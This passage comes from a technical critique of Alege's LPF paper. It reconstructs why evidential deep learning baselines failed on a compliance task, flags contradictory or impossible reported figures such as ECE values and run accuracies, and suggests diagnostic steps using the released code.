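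Suppose some companies got equal probabilities for all three classes and the rest shared a single confidence value. The mean and standard deviation of the confidence then imply that 74 companies had a confidence of one third and 61 had a confidence of 0.93. The rebuilt matrix also places 74 medium companies under "low", although this calculation uses only the confidence figures. If these are the same 74 companies, the assumption should also reproduce the other published scores.

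| Score | Predicted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-probability | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Brier score | 0.136 | 0.137 |
| ECE | 0.193 | 0.214 |

The fit is close. The 61 confident predictions surely varied, which would make the ECE somewhat higher than predicted. The network probably learned to give evidence for "low" and "high" but never for "medium". A medium company would then have received no evidence, so its three probabilities would have been equal and the code would have chosen the first class in the list, "low".

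This looks like the stall Pandey and Yu described, in which evidence for the wrong classes falls to zero before the correct class has any. If so, the averaged embeddings contained nearly everything the network needed. Reading "no evidence" as "medium" would give 21 + 74 + 37 = 132 correct answers out of 135, or 97.8%, the same accuracy as LPF-SPN.

The labels may also have been in the wrong order. Swapping "low" and "medium" in the printed matrix would make all but one of the 139 predictions correct. But the printed matrix contradicts the published accuracy, and the rebuilt one doesn't look like the result of a swap, because the companies labeled "low" are classified correctly.

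### Is FEVER a test with several sources?

FEVER is the only domain with real text, so it matters whether the evidential baselines had several sources for each claim there. The sample record that Alege prints has one source, a sentence about South Korea's population density, but the logs of individual predictions list five sources for each claim. The preprocessing description covers the record format and label conversion but doesn't resolve the difference.

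If each claim has one source, the task is an ordinary single-input problem with no copied labels, and having several sources could not explain why both baselines failed. If each claim has five sources, the VAE remains a strong control because it reached 99.9% validation accuracy when trained on single sources.

That accuracy is surprising, since the earlier systems Alege cites scored 89–91% on FEVER. Alege attributes the jump to 99.7% partly to clean data, and notes that the test samples differ. The preprocessing may also reveal the label. Thorne and colleagues recorded supporting or refuting sentences only for claims with a verdict, but the sample record pairs a sentence with a claim labelled "not enough info". If the preprocessing chose sentences for such claims differently, a network could learn to recognise that difference without checking the claim. The published description doesn't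 show whether this happened.

A non-evidential network found a signal in this data that identified almost every label, but the evidential networks missed it. Since one source is nearly enough to identify the label, the multi-source structure is unlikely to have caused their failure.

### Figures that contradict one another

Several results appear in the paper with more than one value.

| Result | In the main results | Elsewhere in the paper |
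|---|---|---|
| EDL-Aggregated accuracy, compliance | 43.0% | 42.9% and 56.3% |
| EDL-Individual accuracy, compliance | 28.1% | 43.7% |
| BERT's ECE, compliance | 3.2% | 12.1% |
| LPF-SPN errors, compliance | 3 | 5 in its confusion matrix |
| LPF accuracy, FEVER | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| LPF-SPN mean accuracy, all domains | 99.3% | 94.6% |

The alternative figures for the evidential baselines, which may come from an earlier run, also match simple patterns. An accuracy of 56.3% is 76 out of 135, the score a network would get by answering "medium" for every company. The 43.7% for EDL-Individual is 59 out of 135, the number of low and high companies combined. Neither pattern is certain because macro-F1 scores are missing for these figures, but there is no sign in them that the baselines worked in another run.

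The error counts have a similar problem. Alege reports 21 high-confidence errors for EDL-Individual and defines high confidence as above 0.8 in the error analysis, but all of EDL-Individual's predictions had a confidence of about 0.468. Alege also reports 38 such errors for R-GCN, whose confidence was near one third.

Some figures for other baselines are also impossible. The four language models have a reported ECE of about 80% and accuracies of 94–98%. At 98% accuracy, an ECE that high would require an average confidence of about 0.18, but the most probable of three classes must have a probability of at least 1/3. The appendix lists the models' confidence as unavailable, so the reported miscalibration has no clear basis.

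The evidence on variation between runs is also weaker than it seems. Alege reports 15 runs of LPF-SPN on the compliance task, with accuracies such as 99.67% and 99.72%. A test on 135 companies can't give these values, because a single error lowers accuracy to 99.26%. They match 1,794 and 1,795 correct answers out of 1,800, the size of the FEVER test set. The evidential baselines have results from only one run, so it isn't clear how often their training fails.

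### What the results still support

The contradictions don't show that LPF works badly. VAE-Only, BERT and both versions of LPF all did well on the compliance task, and their macro-F1 scores are consistent with their accuracies once the class sizes are corrected. LPF-SPN was also better calibrated than averaging, which fits the earlier comparison of combination rules. Averaging doesn't become more confident when sources agree, and VAE-Only was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.874 and an accuracy of 0.956.

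The size of that advantage depends on a setting, α, that controls how strongly LPF reduces the weight of unclear documents. LPF-SPN's ECE was 1.5% with α = 0.1 and 17.9% with α = 2, the recommended starting value, although accuracy hardly changed. In the companion paper, Alege concedes that plain averaging was better calibrated than LPF when there were five sources (an ECE of 3.6% against 18.6%). Alege describes a search over 320 combinations of LPF's settings but reports no such search for the evidential baselines.

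The theory doesn't add much here. Alege proves an upper bound on LPF-SPN's ECE, but with five sources the bound is 1.034, and ECE can't exceed 1 anyway. The main paper gives the same bound as about 15%, but its formula, 0.14 + 2.4/√5, equals 1.21.

The companion paper repeats the main paper's figure of 43.0% for evidential deep learning, so that figure doesn't come from a second test.

### What the released code covers

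Alege gives the number of epochs and the layer sizes of the evidential baselines, but not the activation function, the loss, the penalty schedule or the formula that merges the Dirichlet parameters. Any of the missing details could change the result.

The released software is mainly for running LPF. The package's page, Epalea's *Latent Posterior Factors (LPF)*, lists commands for generating data, indexing documents, training LPF and making predictions, but none for training the evidential baselines. The only pretrained model on Alege's Hugging Face page is LPF's compliance model. Alege's preprint record lists a GitHub repository, where the baseline code would be if it is public.

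Someone with that code could separate the possible causes in a few steps:

1. Measure accuracy on the training data, where a low value would point to stalled training.
2. Print the evidence values for single documents. Zeros for every "medium" document would confirm the stall in EDL-Aggregated, and two classes at the same large value would point to a limit in EDL-Individual.
3. Replace the evidential output layer with softmax and keep everything else. If the softmax network also gives constant answers, the fault lies in the data or labels and not in the evidential loss.
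4. Retrain with a smaller penalty or the correct-evidence regulariser, which restored learning in the earlier experiments on stalled networks.

The merging formula is the least likely cause of EDL-Individual's failure. If the network gives every document the same output, any formula that uses only the outputs for a company's five documents gives every company the same answer. The formula itself could cause the problem only through a coding error, such as adding the outputs of all companies together instead of the five for one company.
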